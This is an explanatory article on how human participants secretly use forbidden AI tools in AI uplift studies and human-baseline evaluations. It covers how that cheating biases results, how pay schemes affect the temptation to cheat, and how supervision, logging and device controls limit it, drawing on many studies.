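# Cheating by human participants in AI evaluation studies: pay, supervision, logging and what they leave uncertain

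## Why AI evaluations restrict what human participants may use

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, or of what people can do with its help. In many evaluations, researchers give a model a set of questions and count the correct answers, with no human participants. Others need people to take part. An uplift study is an experiment comparing how people perform with and without access to an AI system. A human baseline is people's score on a test, which researchers compare with an AI system's score. Both comparisons are sound only if the people who were supposed to work without AI actually did. Researchers therefore set rules about which tools participants may use. Forbidden tool use is the use of any resource those rules exclude, such as a chatbot, an AI search summary, a posted answer or another person.

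### Uplift studies and human baselines

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a large but otherwise fairly typical uplift study. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. The treatment arm could use the internet and large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the control arm could use the internet but not LLMs. Everyone worked on the same five tasks in a real laboratory over eight weeks. Four of the 77 people in the treatment arm and five of the 76 in the control arm completed the core sequence of tasks, which is not a significant difference. The control arm is meant to show how such novices do without an LLM, and it no longer shows this if some of its members used one anyway.

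*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for AI models, made of tasks that people find easy. To provide a human baseline, four people independently answered each of 315 candidate questions using pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The rules prohibited LLMs, web search, calculators, code and copy-paste, because the models would have no tools either. Kelly and colleagues used the human answers to help choose the final questions, dropping any that fewer than three of the four people solved. On the 136 questions they kept, 90.8% of the human answers were correct, while the five best models scored between 96% and 98% on the full set of questions and variants. A participant who secretly used a chatbot could therefore have affected both the human score and the choice of questions.

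Some evaluations measure how long people take rather than how well they score. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes this as the time humans take to complete software tasks that the model solves with 50% probability. Participants who use a forbidden assistant could finish faster, which would shorten the measured human time.

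Studies differ in what they forbid. In *SlackBench* (2026), three researchers supplied the human baseline and could use AI tools such as the coding assistant Claude Code. Participants in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) could use the same assistant but could not open the benchmark's repository, where they might have found leaked information. The 24 experts in *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgment, all had an AI model to write their code but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This rule must be harder to enforce than a complete ban on AI, because a model that writes the code for an experiment can also propose the experiment. Restrictions also vary among uplift studies. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had either the model Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so the comparison group lacked the newer model but still had AI.

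Since the rules differ so much, a human score is hard to interpret unless its conditions are public. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers should describe what resources the baseline participants had. Reports in other areas give few such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports in a widely used collection for models that handle images. Of the 49 with a human baseline, only one gave a time limit for its participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

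### How participants reach forbidden help

A participant can break a no-AI rule by several routes, some of which require no bad intent.

- The simplest is a chatbot on the study device, in another browser tab. Hong and colleagues closed this route for their control arm by blocking LLM sites on the device and on the network.
- A second device gets around such a block. A phone on its own mobile connection reaches the same chatbots, and the researchers have no record of what the participant typed. This is the obvious case of off-platform use, meaning AI use through a device, account or site that the study does not record.
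- Any study longer than a day leaves evenings and weekends. Participants in the laboratory trial attended for four hours a day, five days a week. The rules barred them from studying the task topics at home, and barred the control arm from LLM help, but the blocked laptops stayed within study hours.
- Search engines now show AI-written summaries along with their results, so someone who fully intends to obey can read one by accident. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had control participants search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves the summary out.
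- The answer may already be online. A few participants in the same study found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data early for one of the benchmarks, and for the other they asked participants not to look at the answers.
- Other people can help, and they may have asked a chatbot first. Hong and colleagues let participants read discussion forums but not post on them, and blocked email and messaging. The experts whose scores Zhang and colleagues used as a yardstick could consult anything except LLMs and colleagues.

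These routes call for different remedies. A firewall does not stop participants from getting help from a friend, and strict instructions do little to keep them from seeing summaries that appear automatically.

### Why a drug trial has less of this problem

Uplift studies borrow their design from medicine, where control groups are routine. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of how well this design works for AI in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (an RCT is a randomized controlled trial). They approached 53 people who had run uplift studies on LLMs or were running one, and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, of which nine were published, four were under review and three will probably never appear because of proprietary or security concerns. Six of the studies dealt mainly with biology, and the median study had 110 participants.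 Two annotators coded each transcript for recurring problems and remedies.

Expert A, interviewed by Paskov and colleagues, expected cheating to be much more salient in LLM studies than in clinical trials, especially where the control group has the internet. Expert A said that people denied the drug in a clinical trial are "probably not going to be able to acquire it." The manufacturer of an experimental drug controls its supply, but nobody controls the supply of chatbots in that way, and control participants may well already use them.

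Placebos help blind patients in drug trials. A patient on a placebo often cannot tell which group they are in, and so has no particular reason to look for the real drug. Zhang and colleagues note that no placebo exists for an LLM. Control participants therefore know they have not been given an LLM, and most of them know where to find one.

Paskov and colleagues distinguish two ways AI help can reach a control group. Contamination occurs when control participants obtain the AI help that the study meant to withhold, for example by opening the forbidden chatbot themselves. Spillover is indirect, as when someone in the treatment arm learns a good method from the model and explains it to someone in the control arm, who may have broken no rule by listening. Classrooms, laboratories and workplaces are especially prone to spillover because people there naturally exchange information. Putting the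 arms in separate rooms, as Hong and colleagues did, helps prevent spillover but doesn't stop control participants from using a chatbot on their phones.

Experimenters have faced both problems before, but Paskov and colleagues judge the standard remedies inadequate for LLM studies. Their interviewees suggested monitoring the control group and removing violators, offering an amnesty afterwards to people who confess, separating the arms, and supplying restricted devices. Several preferred to design incentives that encourage compliance, and Paskov and colleagues add that strong performance incentives may tempt control participants to cheat. A short, closely controlled study keeps the arms distinct but may not resemble real AI use much, while a long, realistic one gives contamination more chances to occur.

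The interviews are good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but they cannot show how often control participants cheat. The 16 interviewees, 14 of them at American institutions and only one at an AI company, were describing their own studies.

### Which way the error runs

Control participants who secretly use AI usually do better than they would have done alone, which moves their scores towards those of the treatment arm and shrinks the measured uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the same effect from spillover. If AI access makes people worse at a task, contamination hides some of the harm instead. In both cases the difference between the arms shrinks by an amount that depends on how many people cheat and how much cheating changes their scores.

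A trial most directly estimates the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between the arms as assigned, whatever participants actually used. With heavy contamination, this is still a fair estimate of what assignment to the treatment arm did in that study, but a poor estimate of what AI does for people who would otherwise have none, which is normally what readers want to know.

Regrouping participants by the tools they used helps only when researchers can detect that use. In the trial reported in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 101 physicians each worked through medical cases under three conditions, one of which allowed conventional references but no AI tools. A secondary analysis grouped responses by actual use, but it placed all responses from that condition in the no-AI group, so a physician who had secretly consulted a chatbot there would have counted as unassisted.

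When experts cheat in a human baseline study by using AI, they usually raise the baseline, which makes the AI system being evaluated look weaker than it should. The baseline also stops being purely human, because it partly measures another AI system, of unknown version, operated by an expert. If the baseline measures time, a participant with a hidden assistant finishes sooner, so the task appears shorter than it is and the time horizon of any model that solves it comes out too low. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That calculation concerned error in general, not cheating specifically.

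Both patterns have exceptions. Participants in the treatment arm can also break the rules, for instance by using a stronger model than the one under study, which increases measured uplift. And a chatbot doesn't always help. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly at least once, so a rater who copied a chatbot's answer might have copied a wrong one.

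The two common errors both make AI look less powerful than it is. If a study reports large uplift, or a model that beats the experts, any cheating probably worked against that finding. But cheating may also have hidden a real effect in a study that finds little uplift, which makes the study less reassuring than it appears. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were concerned with worst-case misuse, where wrongly finding no effect is the more dangerous error.

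### Location, observation and device control

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists location, supervision level and technical infrastructure as separate items for researchers to document. This separation is useful because descriptions of safeguards often combine the three, and readers may assume that participants who worked in person were also watched and used devices the researchers controlled, even if the study doesn't say so.

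Researchers can monitor participants in remote studies. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biology benchmark, the experts who provided the human baseline worked through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. The researchers told them not to use AI and checked with Upwork's screenshot feature, then compared the submissions by hand with answers from AI models. Screenshots cover only one screen, so they would not show a participant using AI on a phone.

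A study conducted in an office can also be unsupervised. Employees working at their own desks are taking part "in person", but they have their phones and an unrestricted browser. Colleagues nearby may discourage cheating, or they may help with the task. Platform logging, the automatic recording of what participants do inside the study's own software, works equally well at home and in the office, but in both places it misses whatever happens outside that software.

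Device control is distinct from supervision, and each can prevent some forbidden use without the other. A locked laptop would do so in a participant's home with nobody present, and an attentive invigilator could do so in a room full of personal laptops with no technical controls. Hong and colleagues combined a fixed site with study laptops and phones on a filtered network. These measures covered about twenty hours of each participant's week, and the study relied on a rule for the rest.

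## How pay and stakes affect the temptation to use forbidden tools

When participants are unsupervised or have a phone within reach, a rule against AI works only if they choose to follow it. Pay influences that choice. Secretly using a chatbot can raise a participant's score and shorten the work, and pay schemes differ in which of these gains they reward.

### What a cheater gains under four pay schemes

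Suppose a participant working alone needs four hours to complete a study's 20 questions and gets 8 right, but needs only one hour and gets 14 right when secretly using a chatbot. These figures and the pay rates in the table are invented. Honest work earns $120 under every rate.

| Pay scheme | Honest participant | Same person with a hidden chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly: $30 an hour | $120 for four hours | $30 for one hour, or $120 for sitting out all four |
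| Fixed: $120 for the test | $120 for four hours | $120 for one hour |
| Performance: $15 per correct answer | $120 for four hours | $210 for one hour |
| Completion bonus: $15 an hour plus $60 for finishing | $120 for four hours | $75 for one hour |

Pay that rises with the score rewards cheating most, since the cheater earns $90 more and saves three hours. A prize for the top scorers may tempt participants even more, because those who suspect others of cheating can't expect to win honestly.

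A fixed fee pays nothing extra for accuracy, but a participant who uses a forbidden tool to finish in a quarter of the time earns four times as much per hour. Freelancers and crowd workers have the most to gain because they can spend the saved hours on other paid work.

A completion bonus gives participants who would have finished anyway little extra reason to cheat. It tempts those who would otherwise give up. For example, someone who would have quit after two hours with $30 could instead use a chatbot to finish in one hour and collect $75. Such people are probably among the weaker members of a control arm, whose scores AI help can change a great deal.

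Hourly pay, which Zhang and colleagues used in their novice study, removes both financial gains as long as the researchers measure the hours themselves. If participants report their own hours, a cheater can finish in one hour and bill for four, which makes hourly pay work like a fixed fee.

Even well-measured hourly pay leaves other reasons to cheat. Spending hours on questions one cannot answer is dull, and many people now find working without AI unpleasant in itself. One programmer in an experiment by METR (2026), which paid $50 an hour, said "my head's going to explode if I try to do too much" without AI. Pride is another reason, especially for experts who know their scores will represent human ability in a comparison with a machine. Freelancers who hope for more work from the same client and employees whose managers might see the results also have a reason to look competent. Researchers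 can weaken this last motive by keeping individual scores from employers, but they can do less about boredom.

### Whether larger rewards produce more lying

Economists and psychologists usually study lying for money with tasks in which nobody can catch an individual liar. In a die-roll task, participants roll a die in private, report the number and receive money in proportion to it. Researchers look for lying across the group by comparing its reports with what chance would produce. Coin-flip tasks work the same way with two outcomes.

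*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies in which participants could earn more by lying, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On its scale, 0 is what an honest group would report on average and 1 means that everyone claims the highest payment. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The size of the reward made little difference, although the most a participant could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50. An extra dollar was associated with a fall of 0.005 on the scale across studies and a rise of 0.003 within studies. Over $50, that rise would add up to 0.15, which is not trivial, but the two estimates point in opposite directions.

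*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) covered more than 550 experiments with 44,050 participants and added two further tasks. In a matrix task, people search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to ten and report how many they found. In a sender–receiver game, one player can mislead another about which option pays better, usually at the other's expense. The best evidence on reward size comes from 33 studies that randomly assigned participants to a high or a low reward. Larger rewards increased lying in sender–receiver games but not in the other three tasks. Even in those games, how much the reward rose did not predict how much lying increased, so Gerlach and colleagues suspected that something other than reward size was responsible.

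The two reviews cover many of the same studies, so they should not count as independent confirmation. Gerlach and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in almost all their measures of dishonesty.

Average cheating can stay the same when rewards rise because some people cheat more and others cheat less. *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty* describes a die-roll experiment by Hilbig and Thielmann in which "corruptible individuals" cheated more as rewards rose, while "small sinners" cheated less. It also describes an online experiment in which workers in India reported the results of six coin flips and received between $0.50 and $5.00 per winning flip. Over-reporting increased as the payment rose to $3.00 per winning flip, then declined at higher payments. This may be because a large false claim feels worse than a small one or seems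 more likely to attract attention.

*Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?* compares a laboratory study with a maximum payment of £3 and an online study with a maximum of £50. Participants gained an average of 31p (10.3% of the maximum) by cheating in the first and £3.25 (6.5%) in the second. The studies also differed in task and setting, so this is weak evidence about the effect of reward size, though it fits the larger reviews.

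These experiments are some evidence that a study can pay generously without making its participants much less honest. Low pay should not be assumed to prevent cheating, since Gerlach and colleagues estimated that about half of participants lied in sender–receiver, die-roll and matrix tasks, and about 30% in coin-flip tasks, often for small sums. Some AI evaluations also pay far more than participants could gain in these experiments. At $50 an hour, a twenty-hour programming task earns $1,000, twenty times the largest gain from lying that Abeler and colleagues considered.

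### How far a die roll resembles looking up an answer

Abeler and colleagues cite several studies in which behaviour in these reporting tasks correlated with cheating outside the laboratory. But misreporting a die roll differs from consulting a chatbot in ways that matter when judging the effect of pay.

Using a chatbot can save hours of work, while lying about a die roll saves none, so a chatbot can tempt people who would refuse to lie for a few dollars but are tired or stuck. The chatbot's answer may well be correct, and participants who submit it may not have to say anything false unless the researchers ask how they got it. Some people may not think of this as cheating. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* describes an online trivia quiz whose instructions told participants to solve it "alone" but did not mention search engines, and acknowledges that some may have assumed searching was allowed.

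Matrix tasks are a somewhat closer comparison because they test skill. Gerlach and colleagues observe that the wish to appear honest can conflict with the wish to appear competent in these tasks. Participants in matrix tasks also tended to exaggerate less than those in die-roll tasks, although a similar share lied. One explanation is that a very high score looks suspicious when hardly anyone can achieve it honestly. In 91% of the matrix tasks, no participant solved every grid. Abeler and colleagues supported this explanation with an experiment in which people drew from an urn and reported the result. When they raised the share of winning draws from 10% to 60%, which made a claimed win more believable, the share of people who lied about a losing draw rose by almost 30 percentage points. A novice with a hidden chatbot can similarly avoid suspicion by using it on a few questions and leaving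 others wrong.

Ludwig and Achtziger (2021) ran a more direct test in an online experiment. Ludwig, Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023), in *Order-constrained inference to supplement experimental data analytics in behavioral economics*, reanalysed its data. Participants answered four short reasoning puzzles. Half received a well-known version whose answers were easy to find online, and half received a reworded version that needed the same arithmetic but could not be answered with a quick search. Within each version, some participants received a fixed bonus and others were paid for each correct answer. The software recorded whether they switched browser tabs during the test.

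| Puzzles and pay | Participants | Switched tabs at least once | At least two of four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable, fixed bonus | 76 | 20% | 38% |
| Searchable, pay per correct answer | 83 | 34% | 54% |
| Not searchable, fixed bonus | 73 | 18% | 42% |
| Not searchable, pay per correct answer | 67 | 21% | 30% |

Performance pay was associated with higher scores only when participants could look up the answers. Ludwig and colleagues compared three explanations for this pattern: pay increased effort, cheating, or both. The data supported cheating alone about six times as strongly as either alternative. This ratio stayed between roughly five and nine when they set a stricter threshold for a good score or excluded people who already knew the puzzles.

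The original paper's conclusion was more cautious. Its analysis of tab switching alone showed only a tendency towards more cheating under performance pay. Tab switching is also an imperfect measure, because nearly a fifth of participants did it even when there was little to find, and the software could not detect phone use. The reworded puzzles might also have been slightly harder, in which case the scores would not have shown a small increase in effort.

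Still, this experiment is much closer to an AI evaluation than a die roll is, and it suggests that tying pay to the score matters more than the amount paid. Its finding that rewording a puzzle stopped participants from looking up the answer with a search engine is less reassuring now, because a current chatbot would solve the new version. Participants can therefore get help with many questions whose answers are not online.

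### The trade-off between effort and honesty

Researchers have good reasons to reward performance, even though paying everyone a flat rate is the obvious way to reduce the temptation to cheat. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers on how people make decisions with AI and found that 36 mentioned using or varying incentives for a stated purpose. The main purpose was realism, with bonuses meant to simulate the stakes of a real decision or keep participants attentive. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proper incentives may have a dramatic effect on performance in an uplift study, but bonuses may also motivate participants to break the study's conditions.

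Paskov and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off in using participants who lack strong incentives to perform well. Contamination may be less of a problem with such participants, but they also lack the motivation of the people they are meant to represent. This is a serious weakness in research on misuse, because someone trying to build a weapon would presumably persist through difficulties that would make a paid volunteer stop for the day.

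Low effort can also distort the comparison between the study's arms. A person with a chatbot may get a decent answer from one prompt, while a person without one has to read, search and think. If flat pay leads both to try less hard, the control participant's results probably suffer more, and the study exaggerates uplift.

The two errors act in opposite directions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose motivated novices would score 30% alone and 45% with a model, a true uplift of 15 percentage points.

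- Under flat pay, the control arm slackens and scores 22%, while the treatment arm scores 42%. Measured uplift is 20 points.
- Under performance pay, everyone tries hard, but a fifth of the control arm secretly uses a similar model and scores 45%. The control average rises to 33%, and measured uplift falls to 12 points.

Flat pay could instead hide uplift when a task requires careful work with the model, including checking its claims and asking follow-up questions. Unmotivated participants may do this badly, which would lower performance more in the treatment arm than in the control arm.

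How much flat pay reduces effort is uncertain. *Priming Intelligent Behavior* reports that participants who earned 20 pence for each correct answer did better on a general knowledge test than those who received only a flat 50 pence. The difference was moderately large, at 0.63 standard deviations, but the comparison involved about 40 people, and the reported p-value of 0.026 is one-sided. The two-sided value would be just above 0.05. Schwab and Somerville (2022) tested people on what they had learned from educational videos. In their first experiment, paying for correct answers made no significant difference, whether people were tested immediately or after a delay, although the paper, *Raising the Stakes for Online Learning*, reports that money did help under certain conditions. Ludwig and Achtziger's experiment also showed no sign of a benefit on its unsearchable puzzles.

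All of these tasks were short, so they provide little evidence about the fourth hour of a difficult test or the fifth week of laboratory work, when effort is most likely to flag. A researcher could reasonably conclude that the need for motivation on long tasks justifies the risk of performance pay in a closely supervised session, where participants have few chances to cheat. For unsupervised work, a good hourly rate is safer because it doesn't reward a higher score, and the experiments on reward size suggest that generous pay in itself does little harm.

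The pay scheme also affects how to read a result. If a study with flat pay finds little uplift, low effort in the control arm is unlikely to explain it, though hidden AI use might. If a study with performance pay finds a large uplift, cheating in the control arm is unlikely to explain it, and low effort is a less likely explanation than it would be under flat pay.

### Paying participants to comply

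Researchers could also pay participants for following the rules. A participant might receive a bonus if a reviewer checks their screen recording and finds no forbidden tools. Several experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues favoured such incentives, but the article reports no test of one. No published AI evaluation appears to have offered a compliance bonus to a random subset of participants and compared their rule-breaking with that of the rest.

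Under the performance pay in the first table, cheating brings in $90. If the recording exposes one cheater in three, a $50 compliance bonus deters little, because a cheater loses only about $17 of it on average. The bonus would have to exceed $270 to outweigh the financial gain, and the cheater would still save three hours. Under properly measured hourly pay, cheating brings in no extra money, so the same bonus only has to outweigh boredom and pride as motives. Compliance bonuses therefore make most sense on top of flat hourly pay.

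How well a bonus for following the rules deters cheating depends on how much the recording captures. A participant who cheats on a phone still collects the bonus, so the scheme might push people from a browser tab, which researchers could have detected, to a second device. It also costs honest participants money whenever a reviewer mistakes an innocent action for cheating, and they may resent this enough to leave.

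Experiments on lying offer some indirect support for the idea that observation can reduce cheating even without a fine. Abeler and colleagues found less over-reporting when a computer made the random draw and the researchers could recover the true result, even though a double-blind procedure was meant to reassure participants that lying would have no further consequences. However, participants in that experiment couldn't avoid the computer's record, whereas a participant in an evaluation study can cheat on a phone that isn't logged.

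Bonuses can also conflict with the post-study amnesty that some of the same experts proposed. If confessing to AI use forfeits the bonus, participants whose recordings don't show their AI use have a reason not to confess. Researchers who want both would have to pay the bonus to people who confess and withhold it only from those who deny AI use that the recording shows, but that would weaken the incentive to obey the ban.

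### Refusal to work without AI

Some people respond to a no-AI rule by declining to take part. The clearest evidence comes from METR's experiments on programmers' productivity. In the first, which used data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI.

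This experiment had more trouble recruiting and retaining developers because more of them did not want to do half their work without AI. In surveys, between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had not proposed some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to work that would take 20 hours by hand. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task after learning that they could not use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks.

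Each kind of refusal removes people or tasks for which AI probably helps most. A task that AI shortens from 20 hours to 2, a 90% saving, never enters the data. In the second experiment, METR estimated that AI reduced completion time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones. Both confidence intervals included no effect, and METR considers the figures a likely lower bound on the true benefit. The selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but the missing developers may be the heaviest users of AI.

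METR believes that pay probably contributed to this, since it had cut its rate from $150 to $50 an hour between the two experiments, but it attributes most of the change to developers' higher expectations of AI. The data cannot separate the two explanations because the tools improved in the same months that pay fell.

METR is considering several remedies, including shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers do not choose. It could also assign each developer to work always with AI or always without it. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more people might refuse to join, and the experiment would need more participants to detect the same effect.

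If control participants who rely heavily on AI drop out of an uplift study after random assignment, those who remain may be better at working without it, which raises the control average and shrinks the measured uplift. Human baselines can also become unrepresentative when experts refuse to take part without AI.

Higher pay may bring back some developers who would otherwise decline to work without AI, but it does not make them like the ban. A developer who declines at $50 an hour and accepts at $150 may still dread the tasks without AI, and will often do them on a computer where a coding assistant is already installed.

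## What in-person supervision and controlled devices prevent

Researchers who supply the computer can make sure it has no coding assistant. If they also choose the room and supervise the session, participants have fewer ways to get forbidden help, and the study depends less on pay and goodwill. But each measure blocks only some ways of getting help, and even studies that combine several measures don't block them all.

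### Which route each measure closes

Human observers are the main defence against a second device, because they can see someone using a phone that the firewall does not cover. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, placed two proctors (exam supervisors) in each room where students learned about a topic and wrote an essay on it. Staff asked the students to put their phones away, and the proctors noted any use of unauthorised resources on a seating chart. Each room held about 13 students, so each proctor had six or seven to watch, and nobody was looking at a given screen most of the time. Dividers between the desks stopped students from reading each other's screens but may also have hidden some screens from the proctors.

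Study-issued computers come without the participant's own accounts, browser extensions and saved conversations. Hong and colleagues provided smartphones as well as laptops, so participants had less reason to use their own phones while working. Participants may still have had their own phones with them, since the paper does not describe collecting them.

Blocking AI tools on a device still works if the device joins another network, while blocking them on the network also covers personal devices that connect to it, but not a phone using mobile data. Hong and colleagues used both methods, and blocked AI summaries in search engines as well as chatbots. A blocklist covers only the tools that researchers know about, and AI features now appear inside ordinary websites. Their list included Reddit Answers, which is part of a discussion site that participants were free to read. Blocking also limited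 participants in the treatment arm to models from three companies, which kept them from using models that weren't under study.

Separate rooms limit spillover and make proctoring easier. If nobody in a room may use a chatbot, a proctor who sees one in use does not need to check which arm the student is in. Rooms can differ in other ways that affect results, so Contractor and Reyes drew lots in each time slot to decide which of two rooms would allow AI.

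A ban on messaging stops participants from getting help from other people, and Hong and colleagues used software to help enforce theirs. They could not do the same for their ban on homework, because participants were at home with their own devices. With such a rule, keen participants at least know that reading up on the task in the evening is a violation, which they might otherwise consider diligent.

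### Eight weeks in a controlled laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues combined these measures over 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Only rules covered the evenings and weekends.

The pay gave participants little reason to break those rules. They received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol. If the bonus depended on staying until the end, as the wording suggests, secretly using a chatbot would not have earned them more. The researchers also excluded anyone who refused to follow the study's rules or accept random assignment.

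Other features of the trial may have increased the temptation. All 153 participants took a four-hour course in using LLMs before the researchers assigned them to an arm, so the control participants had just learned to use the tools they then had to avoid. Between weeks two and eight, the control participants also became more convinced that an LLM would have helped them, while participants who had LLMs became less convinced of their value.

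The ban does not seem to have driven people away, although a ban did in METR's experiment with programmers. Participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, and 64 people in each arm attended at least 35.

In an exit survey, control participants reported whether they had used an AI tool during the study. Of the 76, 65 said never, two said once, two said occasionally (in no more than a quarter of sessions) and none said often. The other seven did not answer because they had withdrawn or the researchers had lost touch with them. The four who reported using AI were 5.3% of the control arm, or 5.8% of those who answered. The question did not distinguish between use in the laboratory and use at home. Given the firewalls, use at home seems more likely, but participants could also have used personal phones in the laboratory.

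Excluding the four people who admitted using AI changed none of the trial's conclusions, but this check doesn't cover anyone who used AI and denied it. Exit surveys in general have this weakness.

The treatment arm did no better than the control arm on the core sequence of three tasks (5.2% against 6.6%). On one of those tasks, cell culture, 68.8% of the treatment arm succeeded against 55.3% of the control arm, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). The treatment arm had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. A later analysis that pooled all five estimated that LLM access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

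Some evidence suggests that hidden AI use in the control arm does not explain why the main result showed no benefit. Within the treatment arm, people who used LLMs more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so a little evening use by a few control participants probably did not change the result much. But people chose how much to use the models, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit.

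A more ordinary explanation is that the tasks were too hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% in the control arm and 40.4% in the treatment arm. So few participants finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It could easily have missed a moderate benefit even if everyone in the control arm had followed the rules.

### Proctors without a firewall

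Contractor and Reyes relied more on people than on software. They ran their experiment in spring 2025 at Middlebury College in the United States, where more than 80% of students already used AI. In the first of two sessions, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words. In one room, students could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account already open. In the other, staff told them aloud and in writing not to use AI, and their computers opened on Google, Wikipedia and the college library. Everyone then took a short test without outside resources. Students earned $50 for attending both sessions, plus lottery tickets for correct answers and good essays, so the pay rewarded performance only weakly.

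The researchers checked compliance through the proctors' notes, the records of the ChatGPT accounts they had provided and a survey in the second session, about a week later. They also captured the students' writing at intervals to detect sudden large blocks of text. In the survey, 2% of the 104 control students said they had used AI while studying and writing, and the account records showed use by 1%. Those records could not show use of personal accounts, so they add little to the survey. In the room that allowed AI, about 68% of students used it.

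Compliance was worse in the test, in which neither group was allowed to use AI. Each figure below for the AI-allowed group is the rate in the AI-forbidden group plus the experiment's estimated effect.

| Violation of the test rules | AI-forbidden students | AI-allowed students |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by a proctor | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| Admitted unauthorised AI use | 2.0% | 10.6% |
| Either | 4.9% | 17.5% |

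The first two figures for the AI-forbidden students add up to the third, so the proctors caught none of the students who later confessed. In the AI-allowed group, they caught about two of those who confessed. Some mismatch is expected, because the proctors recorded the use of any forbidden resource and the survey asked only about AI. Even so, most students who admitted using AI had done so without either proctor noticing, in a room of about 13 people, so in-person supervision does not make cheating nearly impossible.

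Students who had been allowed to use AI a few minutes before the test broke its rules more than three times as often as those who had not. In an earlier draft, Contractor and Reyes suggested that exposure to AI may make people less likely to follow rules against it. A simpler possible explanation is that the students still had the chatbot open in a browser tab. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but blocking the site before the test would have kept students from using the chatbot in either case.

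These violations helped the treatment arm, which is less common. AI access raised test scores by 6.7 percentage points, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for at most about 2.2 of those points. They multiplied the 12.6-point difference in violation rates by the 17.4-point gap between the scores of cheaters and non-cheaters. A week later, when nobody had AI, the students who had been allowed to use it still scored 5.1 points higher, so most of the benefit was probably real.

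The essays raise more doubt about the control group. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, flagged 12.8% of the text control students wrote in the first session. Contractor and Reyes attribute this to a mixture of secret AI use, false alarms and students whose own style resembles a chatbot's. False alarms alone are not a convincing explanation, because Contractor and Reyes also cite a test in which Pangram produced almost none. The figure fell to 4.0% in the second session, when the same group wrote essays without any resources.

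A rough calculation suggests that about 18% of the control students would have had to cheat to produce an average of 12.8% flagged text, far more than the reported 1–2%. This assumes that 4.0% is the normal level for honest students and that those who cheated had the same level as the AI-allowed students who got ChatGPT to do the work for them, which was 53.6%.

The calculation may well overstate the problem. Students wrote the second essay from memory in 20 minutes, and hurried prose may look less like a chatbot's than prose written with sources open. Control students could also have copied from an AI summary in Google's results without thinking of it as using AI. Such copying would still be forbidden tool use. Proctors would struggle to notice it, but a block like Hong and colleagues' would prevent it.

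### How much scores change under supervision

Neither experiment had an unsupervised version, so they cannot show how much cheating the supervision prevented. Researchers in education and psychology have compared supervised with unsupervised tests many times, though mostly before chatbots existed.

The largest synthesis that *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* (Scherrer, Petry and colleagues, 2025) describes is a meta-analysis by Steger and colleagues of 49 studies published between 2001 and 2017. People scored 0.20 standard deviations higher without supervision, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. The gap was larger on tests whose answers were easy to find online, and no other characteristic made a significant difference. In particular, the gap did not depend significantly on how much was at stake in the test, which fits the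 evidence from lying experiments that small rewards do not keep people honest.

Later studies mostly agree that people score lower under supervision. Scherrer and colleagues found 14 studies since 2018 that compared average scores. Supervised participants did worse in nine, two found no difference and three had mixed results. Most of these studies used university exams. Among nine studies of intelligence and similar tests, five found no difference, probably because reasoning puzzles were hard to look up. In one of the few randomised comparisons, Karim and colleagues (2014) tested 295 people with or without a webcam. Those without one did better on searchable questions but not on abstract puzzles.

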